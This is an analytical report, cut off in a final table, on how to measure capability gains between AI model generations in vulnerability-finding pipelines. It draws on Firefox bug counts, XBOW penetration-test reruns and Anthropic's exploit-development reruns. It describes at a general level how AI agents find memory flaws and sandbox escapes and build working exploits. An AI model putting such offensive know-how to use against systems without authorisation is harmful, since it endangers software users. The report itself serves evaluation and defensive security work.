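# Measuring capability gains between AI model generations with unchanged deployed pipelines

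## What a pipeline, a scaffold and a model swap are

Many organisations run AI models inside a system that does a regular job, such as searching software for security flaws, and they replace the model when a better one comes out. If they change nothing else, the difference in results should measure how much more capable the new model is. This comparison uses real work instead of test questions, but it is fragile because organisations must also search the same code, spend the same amount of money, have the same number of people check the output and use the same criteria for deciding which results to report. Most of the public evidence comes from vulnerability discovery in 2025 and 2026, with Mozilla's Firefox browser as the best-known case.

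A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To search a codebase, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a scaffold. Some authors call the scaffold a "harness". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its working text at each step, the loop that decides when to continue or stop, the actions it may take, the stored state, and the checks on its work.

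A pipeline is the scaffold plus everything before and after it: choosing targets, checking, human review, reporting and fixing. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a scaffold may carry over from one software project to another, while the pipeline has to fit each project's code, tools and practices. A model swap replaces the model in a pipeline with another, usually newer, one. Mozilla calls this step "trivial" once the pipeline exists, but that describes the engineering effort, not the work of determining what the swap changed.

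### One flaw, from file to fix

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability, roughly, as a flaw in software, hardware or a service that can be exploited to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to show that the vulnerability exists. A zero-day is usually a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, but Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the word only for vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a public patch, so two counts of "zero-days" can measure different things. A CVE (strictly, a CVE ID) is the catalogue number that the CVE Program assigns to a specific vulnerability, though Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff, and one CVE for Firefox 150 covers 154 of them.

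The search starts with choosing where to look. *Needles at Scale* (2026), a study of Windows, treats this "target selection" as a separate problem, because Windows ships with millions of functions and only a few hundred can get an expensive analysis. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic let the model choose. It scores every file from 1 to 5 by how likely the file is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. The search then runs from the highest-scoring files to the lowest.

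Each copy of the model runs in a container with no internet connection, with one file to focus on and a prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where the program might go wrong, and runs the program on a test case. If the hypothesis fails, it revises it and tries again. AddressSanitizer, a crash detector that reports when a program touches memory it should not, provides an unusually good check for memory-handling flaws. Carlini and colleagues credit it with the fact that all 112 bugs from an earlier search of Firefox were real. A run ends with either a bug report and the steps to reproduce the fault, or a statement that no bug exists.

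The resulting bug report is still only a candidate. In the Anthropic pipeline, another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. Professional reviewers then check the most severe bugs before anyone contacts the maintainers.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from that earlier search, which used Claude Opus 4.6. After twenty minutes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model reported a memory flaw of a kind that could let an attacker overwrite data. One researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox release, and two more validated it. The team then filed it in Mozilla's issue tracker with a description and a proposed patch, which the model had written and the team had checked.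 By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla soon encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, so Mozilla did most of the sorting from then on.

When Mozilla's engineers receive bug reports, they remove duplicates of known issues, rate each bug's severity, write and review a fix, and ship it. They rate a bug as highly severe based on predictable crash symptoms, generally without building an exploit to test whether an attacker could use it.

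A single search therefore has several totals, depending on where in this chain one counts. The Opus 4.6 search produced 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for them, 14 of high severity, and the remaining 90 or so concerned ordinary crashes and logic errors, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The gap between discoveries and fixes can be much wider. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

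### The missing counterfactual

Public health researchers have long had to learn from changes they did not control. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposures. The more similar the groups are otherwise, the more informative the experiment is.

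The classic example is John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London, retold in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021). One water company had moved its intake pipe upstream on the Thames and a rival had not, and it was essentially random which of the two supplied a given house in the area. Deaths were significantly lower among the first company's customers, which was strong evidence that water carried the disease. The rival's customers stood in for what would have happened to the first group if the pipe had not moved. Statisticians call that outcome, which nobody could observe, the counterfactual.

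For a model swap, the counterfactual is what the old model would have found in the same weeks, in the same code, with the same budget and the same reviewers. This cannot be observed because the old model has stopped running. The organisation has only the old model's results from earlier weeks, so the comparison is a plain before-and-after design, which Craig and colleagues classify as having no control group. In their example of a design with a control, researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, which introduced a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, with those in England, which had no such policy. England's trends suggested what might have happened in Scotland without the policy. A pipeline that switches over completely has no such control, but an organisation could create one, for instance by keeping the old model running on part of the code.

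de Vocht and colleagues argue that causal claims from natural experiments depend heavily on the assumption that exposure was "as-if" random, and that only detailed knowledge of the assignment process can make this plausible. Model swaps fit this assumption poorly. An organisation swaps because a promising model has just appeared, and it may well increase its budget and staff in the same month for the same reason. A before-and-after comparison cannot then separate the effects of the extra money and staff from the effect of the model.

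The same gap exists across the whole software industry. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but they leave its share undetermined. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool at all.

### Four factors behind every count

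It helps to write a pipeline's yield, the number of true findings it reports in a given period or run, as a product:

Y = D × p × v × r

- D is the number of flaws in the code that the pipeline searches.
- p is the chance that the model, in its scaffold, finds any given one of them.
- v is the share of the candidates that somebody reviews.
- r is the share of the real ones that clear the reporting threshold, the written or implicit rule for what counts as a finding.

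This is bookkeeping, not a theory. Of D existing flaws the model finds D × p, reviewers get to a share v of those, and a share r of what they confirm goes into the published number. Each factor is a fraction of what the previous step left over, so the equation holds by definition. (One wrinkle is that v has to be the share of the *real* candidates that get a review. If reviewers can spot the promising ones and start there, v is higher than the share of the whole queue they work through.)

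Two things about p are easy to miss. It belongs to a model and scaffold together. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same set of general-assistant tasks and found that the benefit of a scaffold varied significantly from model to model, so there is no scaffold-free p to be had from a single setup. And p rises with search effort: the runs, tokens (the units of text that models process), money and time that go into looking. If one run has a chance q of finding a given flaw, and runs are independent, then n runs find it with probability

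p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, p is about 10% for ten runs and about 63% for a hundred, with no change in the model. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Copies of one model presumably tend to overlook the same things, so the real increase is probably smaller, but more runs still raise p. Many runs can also be expensive. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs of their scaffold on the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the most critical flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it in advance.

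Nobody knows D for real software. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by the share of their delivered results that hold up, precisely because people can check each delivered result, while the flaws that a system misses stay unknown. This means that p has no direct measurement in the field. Now compare two models:

Y₂ / Y₁ = (D₂ / D₁) × (p₂ / p₁) × (v₂ / v₁) × (r₂ / r₁)

If D is the same for both models, it cancels out of the ratio of their yields, however large it is. The main appeal of an unchanged pipeline is that it can give the relative gain p₂ / p₁ without anyone knowing how many flaws exist. However, the ratio of yields equals p₂ / p₁ only if D, v and r all stay the same, or if their changes happen to offset one another. For p₂ / p₁ to reflect only the difference between the models, search effort must also stay the same.

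The naive reading can be far off. Suppose an organisation switches to a better model and, in the same quarter, searches more code, hires more reviewers and relaxes its rule for what to report.

| Factor (invented numbers) | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, flaws in the code searched | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| p, chance of finding each | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| v, share reviewed | 40% | 80% | 2 |
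| r, share clearing the threshold | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Reported true findings | 10 | 120 | 12 |

The yield rises twelvefold, but the chance of finding a flaw, p, rises only by half. Each of the other changes is plausible and only doubles its factor, but together they multiply the yield by eight. An outsider who sees the yield go from 10 to 120 and assumes that only the model changed will overstate the gain in p by that same factor.

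Because p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, a rise in p alone can increase yield twelvefold only if the old model found at most one flaw in twelve, about 8%. In the example the old model found 20%, so p could have risen at most fivefold. Even a rough estimate of the old p, perhaps from planting known flaws, can therefore rule out the most extreme interpretations of a jump in yield.

A real improvement can also look like a decline. If the second search covers code with half as many flaws left, perhaps because maintainers have fixed what earlier searches found, the same gain in p gives 25% fewer findings.

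The model itself can also change the other factors. In the Anthropic pipeline the model ranks the files, which affects D, and filters the finished reports, which affects r. Mozilla found that newer models also got better at building test cases and at explaining a bug's cause and impact. Clearer reports probably let the same reviewers get through more of them, which raises v. All of this can happen while the surrounding software stays the same. These effects should count as a capability gain for an organisation deciding whether to pay for the new model, since it would get the better ranking and clearer reports too. Someone who wants to know how much better the model is at finding flaws would need to give both models the same list of files and put their candidates through the same filter.

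## The Firefox record, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026 a team at Anthropic found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. In April Mozilla released Firefox 150, with fixes for 271 bugs that it credits to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic and the press have presented the two figures together, and the second is a little over twelve times the first. The difference can't be attributed to the change of model alone, because different organisations ran the two searches in different scaffolds, and Mozilla had spent weeks improving its scaffold before the new model arrived.

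### Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6

Anthropic's search grew out of an attempt to test models. In late 2025 its researchers noticed that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they collected past Firefox CVEs and had Opus 4.6 look for them in old versions of the browser. It reproduced a high percentage, but it might have seen some of those CVEs in training, so it was unclear how much to trust the result. The team therefore searched the current version of Firefox for unreported flaws.

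The team began with the JavaScript engine, which researchers can analyse separately from the rest of the browser and which runs untrusted code from the web, and then moved on to other areas. They covered nearly 6,000 C++ files in two weeks. The team estimated that the 14 vulnerabilities Mozilla rated as high severity amounted to almost a fifth of all high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70 for that year.

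The team did not publish the cost of the search. It reported spending about $4,000 on a separate test of whether the model could exploit the bugs it had found.

### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla had tried language models on Firefox before, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those models read high-risk code and flagged possible flaws without running anything, and too many of these reports were wrong for the method to scale. After fixing the first issues that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built a scaffold that let the model write and run test cases. It built the scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing systems, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes.

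The first experiments were small and used Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers asked the model to find sandbox escapes, which fuzzing is known to be poor at finding. An attacker who already controls the restricted process that displays a web page can use a sandbox escape to break out into the rest of the browser. The engineers watched the runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts and logic as they went. Once that worked well, they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one target file. They also connected the scaffold to the rest of Mozilla's bug handling and kept revising it with the Firefox engineers who received the bugs.

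Opus 4.6 was already productive in this setting. Mozilla calls the number of unknown vulnerabilities it found "impressive" but gives no count.

Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and swapped it into the pipeline, which engineers had built and debugged with an older model. But the 22 vulnerabilities in the twelvefold ratio come from Anthropic's earlier search, outside that pipeline.

| | Anthropic's search | Mozilla's search |
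|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Who ran it | Anthropic researchers | Mozilla engineers |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's own | Mozilla's own, built on its fuzzing systems and tuned with Opus 4.6 |
| Scope | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, JavaScript engine first | Files and functions picked by human judgement and automated signals; number not given |
| Duration | Two weeks | Not given |
| Spending on the search | Not given | Not given |
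| What the total counts | Vulnerabilities among 112 reports | Security bugs fixed in one release |
| Total | 22 | 271 |
| Severity | 14 high, 8 lower | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low |

### What goes into the ratio of twelve

The two sets of vulnerabilities are closely comparable only in their severity ratings. Mozilla rated 14 of Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities (64%) as high severity, and 180 of the 271 (66%). The ratio among high-severity vulnerabilities is about thirteen to one, so trivial bugs do not explain Mozilla's larger total.

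Weekly rates are harder to compare. Anthropic's team found 11 vulnerabilities a week. Mozilla found about 68 a week with Mythos Preview if it searched for four weeks, roughly six times as many, or about 34 a week if it searched for eight, roughly three times as many. Both durations are guesses, and weeks are a crude measure because one team may have been running many more machines than the other.

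The searches also looked for different things. Anthropic's team started in the JavaScript engine, while Mozilla's first experiments went after sandbox escapes, and several of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla unsealed early as examples are of that kind. Two of the twelve describe bugs that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. Those bugs were there in February too. Either Anthropic's search never reached the relevant code or Opus 4.6 looked at it and missed them, and only the second would say anything about the model. (Mozilla's list doesn't give the model that found each bug, so even the two old ones may not belong to Mythos Preview.)

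As outsiders, Ben Asher and colleagues also worried that they might miss something in the unfamiliar codebase that would make a finding false, and they needed Mozilla's help to learn which test cases it cared about. Mozilla's engineers already had that knowledge and could build it into their pipeline.

Mozilla gives two main reasons for the change over those months. The models became much more capable, and Mozilla "dramatically improved" its techniques for steering them, scaling them up and combining them. It doesn't say how much each contributed. If better techniques and a larger search together tripled the yield, the model would account for a factor of about four, but only about two if they raised it sixfold.

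Most of these differences probably favour Mozilla's total, but at least one works against it, because Mythos Preview searched code in which people had already fixed some of the flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

### April's 423 fixes

Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs in April, including the 271. Another 41 came from external reports. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally and says they split roughly into thirds, so the figures of 37 below are approximate.

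| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Other internal techniques, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| External reports | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

So Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of April's fixes, or nearly three quarters. The figure of 271 covers one release and leaves out fixes in smaller updates before and after it.

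The three grouped CVEs in the published advisory for Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all, so counting CVEs instead of bugs would give three. The total is 45 more than the 271 because the groups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by manual inspection and with other models.

Mozilla also published a monthly chart of security fixes, which runs to April:

| Month | Security bug fixes shipped |
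|---|---|
| Each month of 2025 | 20–30 |
| February 2026 | 60–70 |
| March 2026 | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

The monthly number of fixes had more than doubled by February, before the Mythos Preview fixes arrived, and rose another six- or sevenfold in April. Mythos Preview accounts for most of the April rise. Without the model's roughly 308 fixes, April still had about 115, which is 1.6 to 1.9 times the March total and around four to six times a typical month in 2025. The 41 external reports alone exceeded the usual monthly total for all sources in 2025.

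Fixes unrelated to the new model are the closest thing in the Firefox record to a control group. They also rose by more than half in April, when the new model's results came in. Some of those fixes may come from outside researchers using better models of their own, and some from Mozilla assigning more people to fix bugs. A plain comparison of April with March would wrongly attribute this increase to the model swap.

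The chart dates each bug by when Mozilla shipped the fix, which can be long after someone found it. Three CVEs that Mozilla credited to Anthropic alongside the April work came from bugs that Anthropic's team had reported a couple of months earlier. A spike in April could therefore reflect a burst of discoveries in March or a month of hard work on a backlog.

The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. In the caption to its own chart of Firefox vulnerabilities, Anthropic wrote that the 22 from Opus 4.6 in February were more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025. That seems to conflict with Mozilla's figure of 20 to 30 fixes a month for the same year. Anthropic probably counted CVEs, while Mozilla counted individual bugs, several of which can share a CVE. Comparing a 2025 baseline from one chart with a 2026 total from the other would misstate the size of the jump.

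### The number that would settle it

In April's breakdown, about 308 fixes came from Mythos Preview and about 37 from all the other models in Mozilla's pipeline. That ratio of roughly eight to one is not a reliable measure of the difference in capability. The scaffold and the reviewers were the same, at least in outline, but Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, and it presumably gave the stronger model most of the machine time once it was available. The older models had also been in use for longer, so some of their best finds may have gone into the March releases.

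Running Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's finished pipeline, on the same files and code version as Mythos Preview and with the same number of runs, would show how much the model swap increased the number of bugs found. Mozilla has not published that figure. If Opus 4.6 found 200 bugs under those conditions, the swap added about a third. If it found 90, the swap tripled the yield. If it found about 22, the twelvefold ratio was about right, but only by luck.

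The monthly chart offers only weak evidence about how the two models compare. Total fixes in March were 30 above the top of the 2025 monthly range and 50 above the bottom, so if the usual sources kept producing at their 2025 rate, Mozilla's work with Opus 4.6 contributed at most about 50 shipped fixes that month. Mythos Preview contributed about six times that in April. However, Mozilla was still building and tuning the pipeline during the earlier period, and some fixes for bugs Opus 4.6 found will have shipped later. Mythos Preview seems likely to have found considerably more bugs than Opus 4.6 would have, but the published counts are not enough to calculate how many more.

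Anthropic reran its Firefox exploit test with the newer model, but that test starts from known bugs, so it does not measure how well the model finds new ones.

### Autumn 2026

Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla still uses frontier models to find and fix security bugs, and that many recent releases have included more security fixes. They also describe two changes that make the autumn figures hard to compare with the spring ones.

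Two changes affect the vulnerability counts per release. The first is a faster release cycle since September. Mozilla's index of advisories lists Firefox 158, 159, 160 and 161 at two-week intervals from October 13 to November 24. Each release has less time to accumulate fixes, so counts per release should fall if nothing else changes. The second change pushes the counts up. According to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), the organisation no longer groups internally found memory-safety bugs under a single CVE and now issues an advisory for each one. Under that rule, the 316 bugs behind three CVEs in Firefox 150 could have had 316 entries.

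Vulnerability counts vary considerably between Firefox releases, as two press reports show. On September 30, Antipov (2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*. Four weeks later, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reported that Firefox 159 fixed 167 CVEs, of which 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low. Both totals include bugs found by anyone, so they should be compared with April's 423 rather than the 271. Even that comparison is inexact, because each total covers a fortnightly release while the 423 covers a month.

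On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed fixes. Mozilla had begun distributing updates by November 7, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

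OpenAI had described a separate, larger project a day earlier in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated November 4. That project concerns the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In one run, OpenAI's pipeline validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws that could let a user with limited rights gain more control over a machine. The run's API cost was $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Press accounts of the 81 Firefox flaws do not give a cost, duration or number of files.

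It is also unclear when OpenAI found the 81 bugs. Mozilla's October 13 advisory for Firefox 158 credits at least six high-severity bugs to an OpenAI researcher, five of them in the JavaScript engine or its WebAssembly code. The advisory doesn't name a model, so these may be among the 81 or separate from them. If they are among the 81, OpenAI was searching more than three weeks before the launch.

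Comparing 81 with the 180 high-severity bugs from Mythos Preview would repeat the mistake of the twelvefold ratio. OpenAI used its own team and methods, and by the time it searched Firefox, Mozilla had removed hundreds of bugs and developers had since added new code. The lower count therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is the weaker model. OpenAI did supply a baseline for Linux. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the same research harness, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 working exploits and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948. The accounts of the Firefox work include no such baseline.

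The 81 flaws are still informative about Firefox. Mozilla wrote in the spring that it had not found all of the browser's latent bugs, and after months of further scanning another team could still find dozens of serious ones. Some may be new, but a later search may also find bugs that earlier ones missed.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber had shown 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than previously thought. Mozilla normally rates severity by crash symptoms alone, so a model that demonstrates worse consequences may move old bugs into a higher category. The number of high-severity bugs then rises even though nobody has found a new flaw.

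## The case for measuring in the field

There are good reasons to test models on real software, even though the Firefox totals of 22 and 271 are a poor measure of the gain from one model to the next. Mozilla's engineers and Anthropic's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) have both argued for it, as has XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, in which an AI system attacks a customer's live website, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic and XBOW have also rerun the same tests with different models, which provides better evidence than the Firefox totals.

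### Flaws that nobody has published

If a test consists of known flaws, a model may have read the answers during training. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel and it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Newer models have the same problem. The security company Endor Labs reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (2026) that it removed 63 solutions from a coding test because the model had recalled the software project's own fix.

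No model can recall a flaw that nobody knew about, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that the discovery of a zero-day must be genuine. Testing on unknown flaws is even more important when comparing two generations than when testing one model. A newer model usually has newer training data, which describe more of the known flaws, so its score on those flaws can rise without any gain in skill.

The argument rules out only recall of a particular flaw. Models still draw on their memory of other flaws, and Carlini and colleagues list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons models are good at this work. That seems fine, since human researchers also find new bugs by knowing old ones.

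They also argue that heavily audited code makes a hard test because people have already removed most of the easy bugs. One of their examples is a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The mistake dates from 2003, a code change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it. An old bug isn't necessarily hard to find, though, since it may have survived because nobody looked. Carlini and colleagues note, when discussing a 17-year-old flaw in another system, that models can search files that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them.

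Real software also has no maximum score. A browser with hundreds of undiscovered flaws leaves room for a better model to find more of them. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's test results, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 of the hacking puzzles it ran from an older benchmark, Cybench, on every attempt, so Cybench can't measure any further improvement. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, benchmarks close to their maximum also made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

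Anthropic's red team used zero-day searches partly because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when they first tested it, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They describe the searches as qualitative, useful for showing what a model can do, and say that ideally they would have had good quantitative benchmarks as well. So even this team does not treat a count of zero-days as a precise measure of how far a model has advanced.

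### Testing with a pipeline that already exists

Mozilla's argument is more practical. Mozilla already had a pipeline, so it could start work as soon as it got access to Mythos Preview. The test also makes up for part of the effort it takes, because each true finding is a bug that Mozilla can fix.

Failed attempts can be useful too. In the logs, Mozilla's engineers saw the models try many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had since closed that route by changing the browser's design, and the failures showed that the change worked.

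Mozilla reports that a better model improves the whole pipeline. This is another argument for field tests, since a benchmark that scores only bug finding would miss the other gains. Mozilla gives no figures for the separate parts of the pipeline.

XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) adds that live systems contain flaws that source code doesn't show, because many exploitable flaws come from configuration or from combining components that are each safe alone. Even on a benchmark where every flaw was visible in the code, XBOW found that taking away the live site hurt Mythos Preview's results more than taking away the source code.

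A model's general reputation can also be a bad guide to how well it will work in a pipeline. XBOW found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made its agent worse. One agent running DeepSeek R1 reasoned for many minutes before it sent its first request to the target website. It then wrote an elaborate attack script in which every address was wrong.

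### XBOW's rerun of August 2025

*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes XBOW's best-documented model swap. The company had demonstrated its agent at the Black Hat security conference on live targets from HackerOne, a platform through which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws. A week later, it repeated the run as a fixed-scaffold comparison, keeping the agent's scaffold the same but replacing a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models with GPT-5. XBOW also compared the two sets of models on its internal benchmark.

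| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Unique live targets hacked in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |
| Median iterations to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives among file-read flaws | 18% | None, with almost double the findings |
| Share of the other setup's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |

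The last row shows what share of each setup's flaws the other setup also found. If both percentages describe the same two sets of findings, the shared flaws make up 70% of the old set and 23% of the new one, so the new set is about three times as large (0.70 / 0.23 ≈ 3.0). For example, if the old setup found 100 flaws, the GPT-5 agent found 70 of those and about 304 in total. The number of hacked targets rose less, perhaps because a target counts once no matter how many flaws it has.

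These percentages, 23% for the old setup and 70% for the new one, are also rough estimates of p, the chance of finding any given flaw. Both are probably too high, because a flaw that one setup has already found is likely to be easier to find than most.

In a single run, the GPT-5 agent missed 30% of what the old setup had found. Some of those misses are chance, since no agent finds exactly the same flaws twice. Running the old setup again and comparing its two sets of findings would show how much of the 30% is due to chance.

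The 29% drop in iterations is harder to interpret. De Moor and Ziegler observed that GPT-5 packs long sequences of commands into one iteration, so the drop need not mean 29% less work. Ziegler's later evaluation of Mythos Preview also compares models by the amount of text they produce, because a model can take many small steps or a few large ones.

XBOW's pipeline uses a validator to test each exploit before reporting it. The validator occasionally accepted invalid GPT-5 results for cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker's script run on someone else's web page, so some of the extra findings of that type may be false.

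XBOW has a commercial interest in these results. XBOW argues in its post that its platform brought out abilities that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 had not shown. The rerun doesn't test that claim because the platform was the same in both runs. The near-doubling shows what happened when XBOW changed the models inside the platform. To measure what the platform adds, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 with and without it.

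### XBOW's figures for 2026

XBOW relied mainly on a frozen test for its later comparisons. The test uses open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, kept at the vulnerable version, and counts how many of those vulnerabilities XBOW's agents miss. Because the flaws are known, XBOW can calculate a miss rate, but a newer model's training data may include descriptions of them.

In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 18% and GPT-5.5 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 found so many that Ziegler considers that version of the benchmark no longer useful.

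Two later accounts repeat these figures. Ford's product announcement, *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (2026), gives them as relative reductions, with GPT-5.5 missing 75% fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5 and 44% fewer than Opus 4.6. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports the same fall from 40% to 10%. The three accounts agree because they all rely on XBOW's own testing.

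The 2026 figures are also inconsistent with those from 2025. GPT-5's 79% pass rate in August 2025 implies a 21% miss rate, but in April 2026 XBOW put its miss rate at 40%. XBOW probably made the benchmark harder in between, or gave the agents fewer steps. Either way, the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend.

XBOW also tested Mythos Preview in its agents. The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. The 42% reduction is close to GPT-5.5's 44%, even though Mythos Preview is much better at developing exploits.

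Other parts of the job improved less, and one got worse. XBOW tests how well models judge whether a script is safe to run against a customer's site, using difficult cases that its staff labelled by hand. Opus 4.6 judged 81.2% of them correctly and Mythos Preview 77.8%. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, where Opus 4.6 had followed their intent. This is a counterexample to the idea that a model upgrade improves everything at once, although Mozilla wasn't talking about this task.

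Mythos Preview was also not the best choice once Ziegler took running costs into account. On XBOW's benchmarks, a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate for less money.

### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic regularly runs its models on open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that continuously fuzzes widely used software. Carlini and colleagues describe a version with about 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds input into a program. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

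This design holds constant several things that varied between the two Firefox searches. Both models get the same list of entry points and the same number of runs, and the grade doesn't depend on how many reports people have time to review. A run can still be longer or more expensive with one model than with another.

Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a few at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

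The size of the increase depends on whether a run can count in more than one tier, which Anthropic's description doesn't settle. Each run probably counts in only one, because Anthropic grades each run by its worst crash. In that case, the older models had 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview had 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. If the tier 1 figure also includes the runs that went on to tier 2, the older models had only 150 to 175 crashes, and Mythos Preview had 3.4 to 4.0 times as many.

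Anthropic's other rerun starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model must turn them into a working exploit, which here means reading a secret and copying it to another directory. It gets five trials for each of 50 crash categories, or 250 in all. The test uses Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over a real copy of Firefox.

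Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 trials. The ratio of about 90 is large but very imprecise, because it is based on only two Opus 4.6 successes. It would be about 60 with three successes and 181 with one.

The 181 exploits also varied little. Anthropic found that almost all of them relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a page that summarises the system card's charts. Mythos Preview was still ahead of Opus 4.6, which was at about zero in that version. Overall, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

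### How large was the jump?

All the results below compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts correctly judged safe or unsafe (XBOW) | 81.2% | 77.8% | 0.96 |
| Known web vulnerabilities found (XBOW) | 82% | about 90% | 1.1 |
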